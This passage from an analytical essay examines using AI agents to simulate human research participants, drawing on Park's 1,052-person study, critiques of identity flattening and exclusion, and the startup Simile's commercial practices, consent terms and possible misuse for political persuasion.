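Consent protects people who take part in a study, but another objection concerns those whom researchers and companies no longer ask. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), William Agnew and colleagues reviewed proposals to replace human participants with AI and argued that the proposals conflict with basic reasons for involving people in research, including representation and inclusion.

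Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in 2025 that language models can misportray and flatten identity groups. Web text rarely records its author's identity, so a model told to answer as a member of a group may reproduce what outsiders write about that group. Models also learn to favor likely answers, which hides disagreement within the group.

Park's best reply is that an agent can represent a particular person instead of a group. In the 1,052-person study, Park and colleagues checked whether simulations agreed more with the real participant or with a prediction based only on age, gender, race and politics. Simulations given only a short self-description agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points. Those given the person's interview and survey answers agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points. The extra information also raised the spread of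 simulated GSS answers from 70% to 87% of the real spread. Richer data reduces flattening but does not eliminate it.

It does less for people missing from the sample. Adults without a high school degree should have made up 10.6% of participants, or about 112 people, but the study recruited only about 24. A user could give those 24 agents more weight, but this would not recover the missing people's views.

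Even perfect accuracy would not fully answer Agnew and colleagues, because taking part in a decision gives people influence over it as well as a chance to supply information. Suppose a hospital asks simulated patients to choose between two appointment systems. Real patients might reject both, ask why neither includes transport, or organize against the plan. A simulation could generate the same complaints, but the hospital could ignore them without consequence.

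Park accepts at least part of this objection in his academic papers. The revised study states that its findings do not establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones, and the Smallville paper takes a similar position. But according to The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026), Simile's customers survey simulated people instead of running traditional market research. In the same article, Park says that anyone able to simulate the world could "test out countless interventions".

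This is compatible with his earlier position if companies use agents to narrow a long list of ideas and then consult real people about the best ones. Statements from customers on Simile's home page suggest that practice varies. Wealthfront's head of user research says simulated customers help the team identify areas for ongoing research. A CVS executive says teams can refine an idea until they are confident it is ready for the real world, but it is unclear whether they ask any real customers before the launch.

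Simile also advertises insights from "hard to engage groups". The Smallville paper allows for using agents when participants are hard to gather, but it also warns that models may simulate marginalized people poorly because there is less data about them. Some groups will fit both descriptions, so companies may be most tempted to use agents where the agents are least reliable. Simile also charges partly by the number of agents, and a customer who has paid for a million may overestimate the strength of the evidence.

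### What has Simile published?

The Stanford participants agreed to academic use only, and Park and colleagues say that neither the interviews nor the agents built from them will be used commercially. The Next Web reports that Simile's model began with two-hour interviews of 1,000 representative participants. That sounds like the Stanford study, but The Next Web may have confused the study with Simile's own interviews of a similar number of Gallup panel members. The consent terms restrict only the Stanford data, so Simile is free to use the same method to interview other people on different terms.

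Those terms are not easy to find. Simile's launch statement describes its agents as "based on real humans", but neither the statement nor the company's home page explains what those people agreed to, who owns the agents, or whether customers may use them in election campaigns or to design persuasive messages. Searches for a Simile privacy policy found none.

Persuasion is a particularly difficult case because harmful and helpful uses can look the same. A political campaign could use the same procedure as CVS's medication study to find the message most likely to keep an opponent's supporters from voting. An audit log would record both uses, but someone would still have to decide which to allow.

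An interviewer pressed Park on a broader version of this concern, asking whether perfect prediction would destroy human agency, according to TBPN Digest's *Simile raises $100M from Index to build society-scale AI simulations* (2026). Park responded by discussing the value of understanding why people act as they do, and cited the Oracle from *The Matrix*. The digest misnames his co-founder Percy Liang, so its account may not be exact. Such an understanding could help people who consult their own agents, but a company that controls the agents can use what it learns to influence people who never see the explanation.
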